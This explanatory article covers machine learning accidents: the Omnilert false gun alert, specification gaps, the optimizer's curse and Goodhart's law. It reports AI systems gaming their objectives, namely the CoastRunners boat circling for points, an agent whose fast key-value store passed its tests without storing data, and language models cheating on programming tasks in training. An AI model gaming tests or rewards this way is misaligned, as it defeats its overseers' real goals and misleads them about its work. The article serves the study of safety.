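# Accidents in machine learning: intent, impact and the gap between the real-world task and the model

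## What do beneficial use, misuse and accident mean?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning systems now read X-rays, write text and monitor security camera footage. People sometimes use these systems to harm others deliberately, but the systems can also do harm when everyone involved meant well. Researchers call such unintended harm an accident. CS221, Stanford University's introductory AI course, has taught a taxonomy that sorts cases by intent and outcome into beneficial use, misuse and accident.

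Microsoft Research's app Seeing AI is an example of beneficial use. It narrates whatever the camera faces for people who cannot see. Spear phishing is an example of misuse. A fraudster sends one person a message that fits that person's life well enough to win their trust. Fraudsters did this before AI, but text generators let them tailor messages to many people at once. Both examples come from Stanford's *Ethics and responsibility*, the course module that sets out the taxonomy.

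The accident happened on the evening of October 20, 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, ate a bag of Doritos while he and some friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school district uses Omnilert software to search footage from some 7,000 cameras for guns, and the software flagged the bag. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reconstructed what followed. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image, also mistook the bag for a gun, and forwarded the image to the district. The district's security department saw that there was no weapon and canceled the alert. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, told the school's resource officer, who called the county police. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

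An Omnilert spokesperson attributed the mistake to the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the picture afterwards, said it looked like a bag of chips. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, a CNN report by Tsui and Sottile, quotes his account of the arrest: "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone involved meant to hurt a student, and the district had installed the software to protect students.

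CS221 arranges such cases along two axes, intent and impact, and gives examples for three of the four cells:

| | Positive impact | Negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intent** | Beneficial applications: healthcare, education, science | Accidents: robustness, fairness, security |
| **Bad intent** | ? | Misuse: spam, fraud, disinformation |

The question mark is in the original Stanford course notes, which describe bad intent with a positive result as "exceptionally rare" and offer no example. A hypothetical case is a clumsy fraud that alerts a bank to a weakness.

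Robustness, fairness and security, the entries under accidents, are qualities that a system may lack, unlike healthcare, which is a field, or fraud, which is a crime. A robust system keeps working when conditions change. A fair one, in the course's main example, works about as well for one group of people as for another. A secure one withstands attack. Security's place under accidents is less obvious than the table makes it look, because the two axes leave open whose intent counts. Researchers have shown that stickers on a stop sign can make a computer vision system read it as a speed limit sign. A person who did this on a real road would mean harm, yet the course files security under accidents, presumably because the people who built the vision system meant well.

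The module dates from September 2023, according to Stanford's course schedule. The course still taught the subject in autumn 2025. That term's schedule, Stanford's *CS221* (2025), lists a new lecture called "AI & Society" in the week of November 17, followed by a homework on society.

### Dual-use technology and the scale of abstraction

The table classifies episodes rather than technologies, because the same text generator will serve a student and a fraudster equally well. Stanford defines a dual-use technology as one that people can use both to benefit and to harm, and lists rockets, nuclear power, gene editing and social networks alongside AI. The course module opens with Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Hitler and later worked on the American space program, and with Tom Lehrer's satirical song about him, in which von Braun says that where the rockets come down is not his department.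 The instructors use him as an extreme example of a technologist who leaves the consequences to others.

Stanford's *Externalities & Dual-Use Technologies*, a companion module, gives a less extreme example. Fewer than 1% of the chemicals in commercial use in the United States have undergone a toxicity assessment, so a machine learning system that predicts toxicity from a chemical's structure or properties could do a lot of good. The same software could also help someone design a poison, even if its developer intended only the beneficial use.

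How much of the harm is then the developer's doing? The course's answer begins with a scale of abstraction, which runs from general work to specific work through four points:

deep learning → image generation → face generation → disinformation

The harm is plain in the most specific uses of AI, because a person who uses it in a disinformation campaign can see what the campaign is for. Generating realistic faces is more general. It has honest uses in entertainment, but every improvement also helps people who want to fake a video of a politician. Generating images of any kind is more general still. Much of the research that improves generated images of dogs also improves fake faces, though generating dogs seems harmless and can even make other systems more reliable by giving them extra pictures to learn from. Deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks (programs made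 of many layers of simple calculations), is the most general. All of these uses depend on advances in deep learning, so a researcher who finds a better design for a neural network contributes a little to each of them.

The more general the work, the more diffuse its author's influence on any particular harm, though the total influence can still be large. A better network design improves both medical imaging and deepfakes, and its inventor has little control over which of them other people build. The course leaves open whether such a researcher is responsible for the consequences downstream, but insists that the influence never falls to zero. It also points out that general work can favor some kinds of use over others. For example, differential privacy is a family of techniques for protecting individuals' data, and methods that learn from very few examples help speakers of languages with little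 written text, though research on either is far from any one application.

### Training, objectives, deployment and two kinds of model

Accidents are harder to explain than misuse without some technical vocabulary, which the example of a gun detector can introduce. To build one, engineers typically collect many pictures and label each one "gun" or "no gun." They then use a program with millions of adjustable numbers to give each picture a score, with a higher score meaning that a gun is more likely. At first the scores are useless. The engineers therefore choose an *objective*, a formula that measures how well the scores agree with the labels. *Training* means adjusting the numbers gradually, over many rounds, so that the program does better on the objective. The engineers never write a definition of a gun into the program, and its final settings are whatever scored well on the pictures they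 supplied.

*Deployment* means putting the result to work, here by connecting it to real cameras and to people who act on its alerts. Someone must then choose the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more guns but also mistakes more snacks for guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?*, an explainer by Matthews (2026) for *Newsweek*, Omnilert's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before anyone at the school sees them.

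Some systems learn from the results of their actions instead of from labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after some of them, and gradually favors the actions that bring more reward. The reward serves as the objective. The standard example is a program that plays a video game for points.

The word "model" is more confusing than any of these terms, because people in the field use it for two different things. A *formal model* is a simplified mathematical version of a task. It specifies the inputs, the outputs, the data that represent the world, what counts as success, and the designers' assumptions. A *trained model* is the program that training produces, as in "the company released a new model." Stanford's notes are referring to the formal model when they describe a model as "a lossy approximation of the real world." "Lossy"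 is a term from data compression, and it means that some information has been lost and can't be recovered from what is left.

In the gun detector's formal model, roughly, the system takes a picture and produces a score, and the score is good if it matches the label. The real-world task is to keep students safe, which includes a requirement hardly anyone would think to write down: police should not point guns at a boy with a snack. The formal model doesn't represent a principal who has missed a message, or the difference between a false alarm that a guard dismisses and one that brings armed officers. According to the course, most accidents come from this gap between the real world and the model, and a mathematically optimal answer can still do harm in the real world.

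### The 2016 definition of an accident

Machine learning researchers defined accidents more narrowly before Stanford's table. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined them as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" when people specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. More broadly, the paper described an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task produces harmful results that the designer did not expect.

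"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. The designer may specify the wrong objective. For instance, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The designer may also have a correct way to judge the robot's conduct but be unable to use it often. A person could tell the robot whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone, but not every time it finds one. Finally, the objective may be right but the robot may learn the wrong behavior because it had too little training data or because the data differed too much from the conditions where it is used. Behavior that is safe in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

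The Stanford course defines accidents more broadly than Amodei and colleagues do. In the course, an accident needs only good intent and a bad outcome. The gap between world and model is the usual cause, though the course doesn't claim it is the only one. Amodei and colleagues tie an accident to the task the designer had in mind and to a fault in how the machine learning was done. The course also places fairness and security under accidents, while the 2016 paper lists them, along with privacy and "abuse," as separate topics that are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. According to a footnote in the paper, security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition, while abuse concerns attacks that a criminal carries out with their own machine learning system. Stanford would call the latter misuse.

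The 2016 definition covers only part of what happened to Allen at Kenwood. It fits the software's misreading of the bag well enough. It fits the next failure badly, because the principal acted on the alert without knowing that the security department had canceled it, and no change to the objective or the training data would have told her. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year but sends alerts only to its security team. The county's director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that principals "are not security experts" and that limiting who sees an alert can prevent miscommunication. That remedy does not involve machine learning. The narrow definition did suit the 2016 paper's purpose, which was to give researchers problems they could run experiments on.

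The wider sense of "accident", harm that nobody responsible for building or using the system intended, is therefore more useful for tracing harm to the people it affects. People can still be to blame for an accident, because they can be negligent without intending harm. On November 17, 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Their allegations include negligence by Omnilert, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them.

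### Misuse without malice

"Misuse" has a different meaning in the older study of how people work with machines than it does in AI safety. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories, none of which requires ill will. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how well people will then be able to do their part of it.

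Their explanation of disuse applies to gun detectors. Operators commonly abandon an alarm because it gives too many false alarms, which happens because whoever set it did not consider how rare the danger is. Suppose each of 7,000 cameras gave only one false alarm in ten years. The district would still receive almost two a day, while real guns would be very rare, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

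The two vocabularies conflict most clearly when they classify the same event differently. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By Parasuraman and Riley's definition, this is misuse because the crew relied on a machine that had failed, but it is an accident in Stanford's table.

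The older sense of misuse is still current. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, repeats the four terms and uses misuse to mean over-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses two of the terms, misuse and disuse, in the same way, and adds that over-reliance is typically unintentional. One of its examples is a group of lawyers who submitted a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six of the cases it cited. A human-factors researcher could call that misuse of AI, meaning only that the lawyers had trusted it too much.

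## How can the best answer in a model be a harmful one in the world?

Every step from a real-world task to a working system can lose something. If the loss matters, a program that searches the formal model thoroughly may do more harm than one that searches carelessly, because it is more likely to find an answer with a mistakenly high score.

### From the task to the deployed system

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two imaginary colleagues whose programs work badly for women. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its original data included too few of them. Her co-worker has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, based on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it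 seldom picks women. He collects many more ratings of women, but nothing changes. The program already had enough data on women, but the ratings were a poor substitute for the candidates' actual qualifications, and the new ratings were prejudiced in the same way.

Suppose an employer builds a hiring program. The *task* is to find people who will do the job well. The employer also has unwritten wishes, such as not rejecting someone for having spent a year caring for a parent. Such omissions are hard to avoid. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that AI agents write, points out that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule. People therefore discover some requirements only when a system violates them.

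Engineers then need a *measurable target*, because nobody can observe an applicant's future performance. They may settle for interviewers' past ratings, which reflect anything the interviewers overlooked or held against a group. Other systems use arrests to measure crime, or prescribed pain medication to measure a patient's pain.

The *data* cover only some of the people and situations that the system will encounter. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Programs trained on it are worse at recognizing, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a program trained on a perfectly proportional sample can work poorly for a small group, because the sample contains few examples of that group. Accurate data can also reflect conditions that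 people don't want to perpetuate. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that share.

The *objective* reduces success to a single number. If that number is the average error over all applicants, the program can score well while serving a small group badly. Stanford CS221 mentions the alternative of minimizing the error for the group that fares worst, though this can make results slightly worse for everyone else. A more powerful learning method doesn't fix a poor objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a program with ideal learning and unlimited computation would do as well as possible on the objective, but the objective would still differ from what the developer wanted.

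The *trained model* can go wrong even when the objective is good, because many different programs may score equally well on the same examples. One might rely on applicants' experience and another on the phrasing of their résumés, and the difference would show only when applicants wrote in an unfamiliar style.

After *deployment*, a busy recruiter may read only the ten applications with the highest scores, even if the program's designers meant the score to be one consideration among several. The next round of training then uses ratings of the people the employer hires, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

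### Where researchers locate the fault

In 2018 Ortega and Maini named three stages of this path. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, illustrates them with a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach the right place within a certain time without anything breaking. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does.

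The ideal and design specifications differ if, for example, the formula leaves out spilled coffee. The design and revealed specifications can differ even when the feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) imagines an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so her feedback fitted "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" equally well. An assistant that had learned to book a restaurant would keep doing so after she switched to video calls.

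*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper on systems that act only by producing text, defines misspecification as a designer's mistake in implementing the task. The mistake can be in the training data, which the paper takes to include rewards. Text from the web contains errors and prejudices that designers don't want a program to learn. The mistake can also be in the training process. Suppose people sometimes interrupt a program and want it to learn as though the interruptions never happened. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns this way, but the closely related SARSA does not, so a designer could get the rewards right and still choose the wrong algorithm. The designer may also have failed to specify what the system should do in situations unlike those in training.

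These schemes, and the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", match the steps roughly as follows:

| Step | Ortega and Maini | Kenton and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ideal specification | The designer's intention | The task in the designer's mind |
| Target and objective | Design specification | Misspecified data, including rewards | Wrong objective, or one too costly to check often |
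| Data | Design specification | Misspecified data | Right objective, too little or poor data |
| Trained model | Revealed specification | Misspecified training process | Right objective, wrong behavior |
| Deployment | Revealed specification | Misspecified behavior under distribution shift | Right objective, unfamiliar conditions |

The schemes differ on how to classify a system that had a sound objective and then met unfamiliar conditions. Kenton and colleagues call this misspecification, because the designer never specified the right behavior for those conditions. Amodei and colleagues consider the objective correct and the learning at fault. The disagreement is partly about words, but the first view suggests more careful requirements and the second suggests more varied training examples. The recruiter who reads only ten applications has no obvious place in any of the three schemes, but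 does fit what Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias. Their example is a judge who interprets a defendant's risk score in a way its designers did not expect.

### How much can a wrong model cost?

A short proof limits the damage that a wrong formal model can do. It appears in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI might contribute to catastrophe. Suppose a system has a finite number of options. Each option has a true value U, which measures how good it would be for the people concerned, and a value V in the formal model, on the same scale. Let e be the largest difference between U and V, in either direction, over all the options. The system chooses the option with the highest V, here called s. The option with the highest U is b. Then:

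U(b) ≤ V(b) + e, because U and V never differ by more than e.

V(b) + e ≤ V(s) + e, because no option has a higher V than s.

V(s) + e ≤ U(s) + 2e, because U and V never differ by more than e.

So U(b) is at most U(s) + 2e, and the system loses at most 2e of true value by choosing s instead of b.

An example from Amodei and colleagues can make this concrete. A robot that receives a reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. Suppose the robot has three routes, and the formal model counts little besides speed:

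| Route | V (formal model) | U (true value) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight ahead, through the vase | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B: around the vase | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| C: a long detour | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The robot takes route A, which is worth 2, when it could have taken route B, which is worth 8, so it loses 6. The largest difference between a route's value in the formal model and its real value is 8, so the loss can be at most twice that, or 16. It could reach 16 only if the model overrated the chosen route by 8 and also underrated the best route by 8. Errors about routes that are neither chosen nor actually the best don't add to the loss.

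If route A is blocked, the robot takes route B, which really is the best one left. The formal model still overrates B by 1, but the error does no harm. Now suppose route A is open and a toddler is sitting where the vase stood. The formal model still gives A a 10, because it includes speed but not what is in the way. If the true value of A is now −1,000, the same omission makes the outcome worse by 1,008 instead of 6. A gap between the model and the real-world task therefore matters most in the options that optimization selects and where the stakes are high.

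Optimization often leads to harmful answers. According to Amodei and colleagues, an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so a system may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage, such as the single point by which route A beat route B.

The bound is reliable only if the estimate of e covers every option the system could choose. Engineers who tested the robot only on routes B and C would have found a largest error of 1 and expected to lose no more than 2. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that errors which look small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimization reaches. They add that the proof covers only what U measures. If U leaves out something vital, a small loss of U does not guarantee safety.

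Designers can also easily misjudge e when each option is a long course of action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies what happens when a designer mistakenly gives a program a small reward for reaching a stepping stone to the real goal. Suppose the goal has a reward of 100 but takes a thousand steps to reach, an average of 0.1 per step, and the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for every step the program spends at the stepping stone. The program then gets fifty times as much reward per step by staying there as by pursuing the goal, even though the error is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. The mistaken reward is also a twentieth of the goal's reward in the paper's main example, and the program with the highest score never moves on to the goal.

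Some errors in the reward are harmless, and a few help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a common way of training language models, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that wrong rewards for answers the model hardly ever gives make almost no difference, although this guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. They also showed that a mediocre answer the model already gives often can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, because it crowds out a better but rarer one, so wrongly rating the mediocre answer as poor can speed up learning. In tests with real language models, they found that partial credit for partly correct answers could hurt training when such answers were much more common at the start than fully correct ones. To judge an error's effect, one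 therefore needs to know where training starts and how it proceeds, as well as how large the error is.

### The optimizer's curse

The robot's formal model was wrong in a consistent direction because it ignored obstacles. Errors that favor no option can also cause trouble. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if a decision maker takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

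Suppose two options are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chances. Each estimate is right on average. But the system picks the option with the higher estimate, which is +1 in three of the four possible cases and −1 only when both estimates are low. The chosen option's estimate therefore averages 0.5, although the option is still worth 0. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are worth 0 and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

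The decision maker in these examples is disappointed but loses nothing, since all the options are equally good. Losses arise when the choice is between a well-understood option and poorly understood ones. Suppose a familiar option is worth 1 and its estimate is exactly 1, while three others are worth 0 and have estimates as noisy as those in Smith and Winkler's illustration. At least one of the worthless options will have a higher estimate than the familiar one about 40% of the time. With 30 worthless options, this will happen more than 99% of the time. A wider search makes the choice worse here, and the 2e bound doesn't apply, because errors on a bell curve have no maximum.

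Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before choosing. Bayesian statistics does this by pulling each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing the evidence, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. A high but unreliable estimate then no longer beats a slightly lower, reliable one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that both their paper and a similar one from the following year used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn from the whole set of options how far to pull each estimate. The adjustment requires a sensible idea of how noisy the estimates are, and it would not have saved the vase, because the robot's designers did not know they had left it out.

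The expected disappointment from the curse also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations. When one option is far better than the rest, noise seldom changes which one is chosen.

### Is the gap explanation trivially true?

Stanford's notes use "misspecification" to mean whatever a formal model loses from the real-world task. By that definition, every formal model is misspecified, including those behind systems that work well. Anyone who investigates an accident will find a gap between the task and the model, and would have found one even if there had been no accident. The existence of a gap therefore explains little about the harm, just as the presence of oxygen explains little about why a house caught fire.

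Sienicki and Sienicki make the related objection that a difference between the goal designers specified and the goal they intended does not by itself show that the system has a dangerous defect. Suppose the formal model in the robot example had doubled every true value and added 5. Routes A, B and C would have scored 9, 21 and 19. Every score would be wrong, by as much as 13, but the robot would still take route B, the best one.

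They propose a narrower test, which is to decide first which options are acceptable and then check whether any option with the top score falls outside that set. If one does, the objective may be defective. Even then, an accident may not happen, because the trained model may not maximize the objective, or a restriction on the system's actions could block the harmful option.

Krentsel and colleagues also do not treat abstraction as a flaw, because nobody could test software against every detail of the world. An omission matters only if it affects whether the result is what people wanted. They divide the gap into a *requirement gap*, between what people want and what they wrote down, and a *model gap*, between the conditions a test assumes and those in actual use.

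Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a kind of database that saves a piece of data under a label and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could regenerate each value instead. The written requirements did not include keeping whatever users put in, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to include it. That omission was a requirement gap, while the unrealistically predictable test data were a model gap. The two gaps need separate repairs, because fixing either one would leave the other in place.

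Sometimes no gap remains. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and, if the sum is 256 or more, subtracts 256. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can state the correct output for every pair and prove that the circuit's logic produces it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that both gaps are then closed for that property. The proof does not cover how fast the circuit runs or how hot it gets, so anyone who cares about speed or heat must extend the formal model. Krentsel and colleagues also argue that in an open and changing world, no one can generally certify that a model includes everything important.

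The gap explanation becomes informative when we name an omission and claim that the harm would not have happened without that omission, because this claim can turn out to be false. The man with the hiring program began with a good explanation of this kind, that his data contained too few women. He ruled it out when he added women and the predictions stayed the same.

Explaining the arrest at Kenwood High School takes at least two claims of this kind. One might be that the gun detector had learned from too few pictures of snack bags in poor light, which engineers could check by adding such pictures and running the detector again. But that would explain only the false alarm. Explaining why the police came requires a different omission, which is that the alert system let a principal act on an alarm without making sure she had seen the cancellation.

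## What goes wrong when the system is given the wrong target?

A hiring program that learns from prejudiced ratings and a robot that knocks over a vase both have faulty targets, but they need different fixes. The ratings are a bad proxy because they differ from what the employer cares about. The robot's owner does want it to move a box, but that target leaves out everything else in the room. A target can also be faulty because the task makes no sense as posed.

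Stanford's example of an ill-posed task is classifying a person's gender from a photograph. If gender means how people identify themselves, a photograph may not show it. The program also has to pick from a fixed list of categories, so it will always be wrong about anyone the list leaves out. More pictures and a larger network would solve neither problem, so the designers would have to change the task or drop it.

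An objective that ignores side effects is hard to fix because nobody can list them all. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. People have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average. They therefore consider penalizing the robot for any change to its environment. In the simplest version, the robot would lose reward whenever the room differed from its original state, so it would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

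### The boat race

The classic example of a bad proxy comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used in 2016 to test reinforcement learning programs. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they used the score as the reward.

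The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The learning worked well, and a weaker program might never have found the lagoon.

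DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, and here they did because the targets reappeared. If each target had counted only once, circling the lagoon would have earned nothing after the first lap.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

The boat harmed nobody, but a similar mistake affected the care of patients across the United States. Many health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these products. They had the software's scores, the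 data behind them and records of what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get.

The patients received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main comparison covered 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

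Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The score therefore did not reflect medical need equally well in both groups, and a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify for extra help. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

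This happened because the software's target was how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do, but Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. On average, care for Black patients in the study cost 12% more than care for White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have found little wrong with it.

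The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It counted 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that this reduced the bias by 84%, which would leave roughly 8,000 of the excess conditions.

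Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other kinds of data to select patients. That is a fair point about how much harm the score did by itself, since doctors could recommend patients whom it had ranked too low. But only 18.2% of the patients in the program at the hospital studied were Black, which suggests that doctors' judgment did little to offset the scores.

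### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this observation, now known as Goodhart's law, in full. A more popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

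Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identified four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

- **Regressional:** The proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for one gives less of the other than expected. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. The optimizer's curse works in the same way, and the same Bayesian adjustment helps.
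- **Extremal:** The proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extremes, as with the bleach.
- **Causal:** The proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, so a program that learns to score answers may favor length. Selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
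- **Adversarial:** Someone deliberately games the proxy, as a student does who learns the marking scheme instead of the subject.

The harm from the regressional mechanism depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy that equals the goal plus random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring options.

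The extremal mechanism is the easiest to miss in testing, because proxy and goal can rise together for a long time before they diverge. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a company that ranks posts for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value of a ranking is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The company uses the sum of revenue and engagement as its proxy.

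Suppose the company starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. The system then shifts resources from the second pair to the first:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first three rows, true value rises with the proxy. A company that tested the system over that range would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 but lowers true value by 1.9, leaving it below where it started. The trade-off worsens because the squares make an extra unit of revenue use up far more of the limit when revenue is high than when it is low.

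In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models began to cheat on programming tasks during training when their true performance leveled off, and two others did so when theirs dropped.

### What happens if an objective leaves something out?

The ranking system's losses stopped at 14.1 because diversity and well-being could not fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the things left out of the target can fall far enough, there is no limit to how bad the result can be.

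In this setting, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of any one if the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. The system has a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes, and its score rises with each attribute covered. The system keeps improving its score until it is as close as possible to the highest achievable.

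If the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its target will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count, so it would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem's condition for disaster is that, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimization will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective covers and whatever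 method the system uses. Diminishing returns can produce the condition, because more revenue is eventually worth less than whatever the company gives up for it. The condition is also necessary. Without it, a system could maximize some incomplete objective while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

This is consistent with the 2e bound from the previous section. The bound limits the loss when the formal model's largest error is finite, but here the error grows as the omitted attributes fall.

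The theorem shows that a fixed, incomplete objective is dangerous in the long run, but not how soon the danger begins. Optimization improved the company's ranking for the first half of the table. People can also avoid two of the assumptions in practice, by changing the objective and by stopping the system before it reaches its limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the system's objective at regular intervals can help. Each time, the person gives it a new objective covering the attributes that are currently worth most for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worthwhile and the true value is 20, the highest possible, so the person should stop. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. If the system might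 destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

Another solution is to keep the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the system would then have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which is the side-effects problem again.

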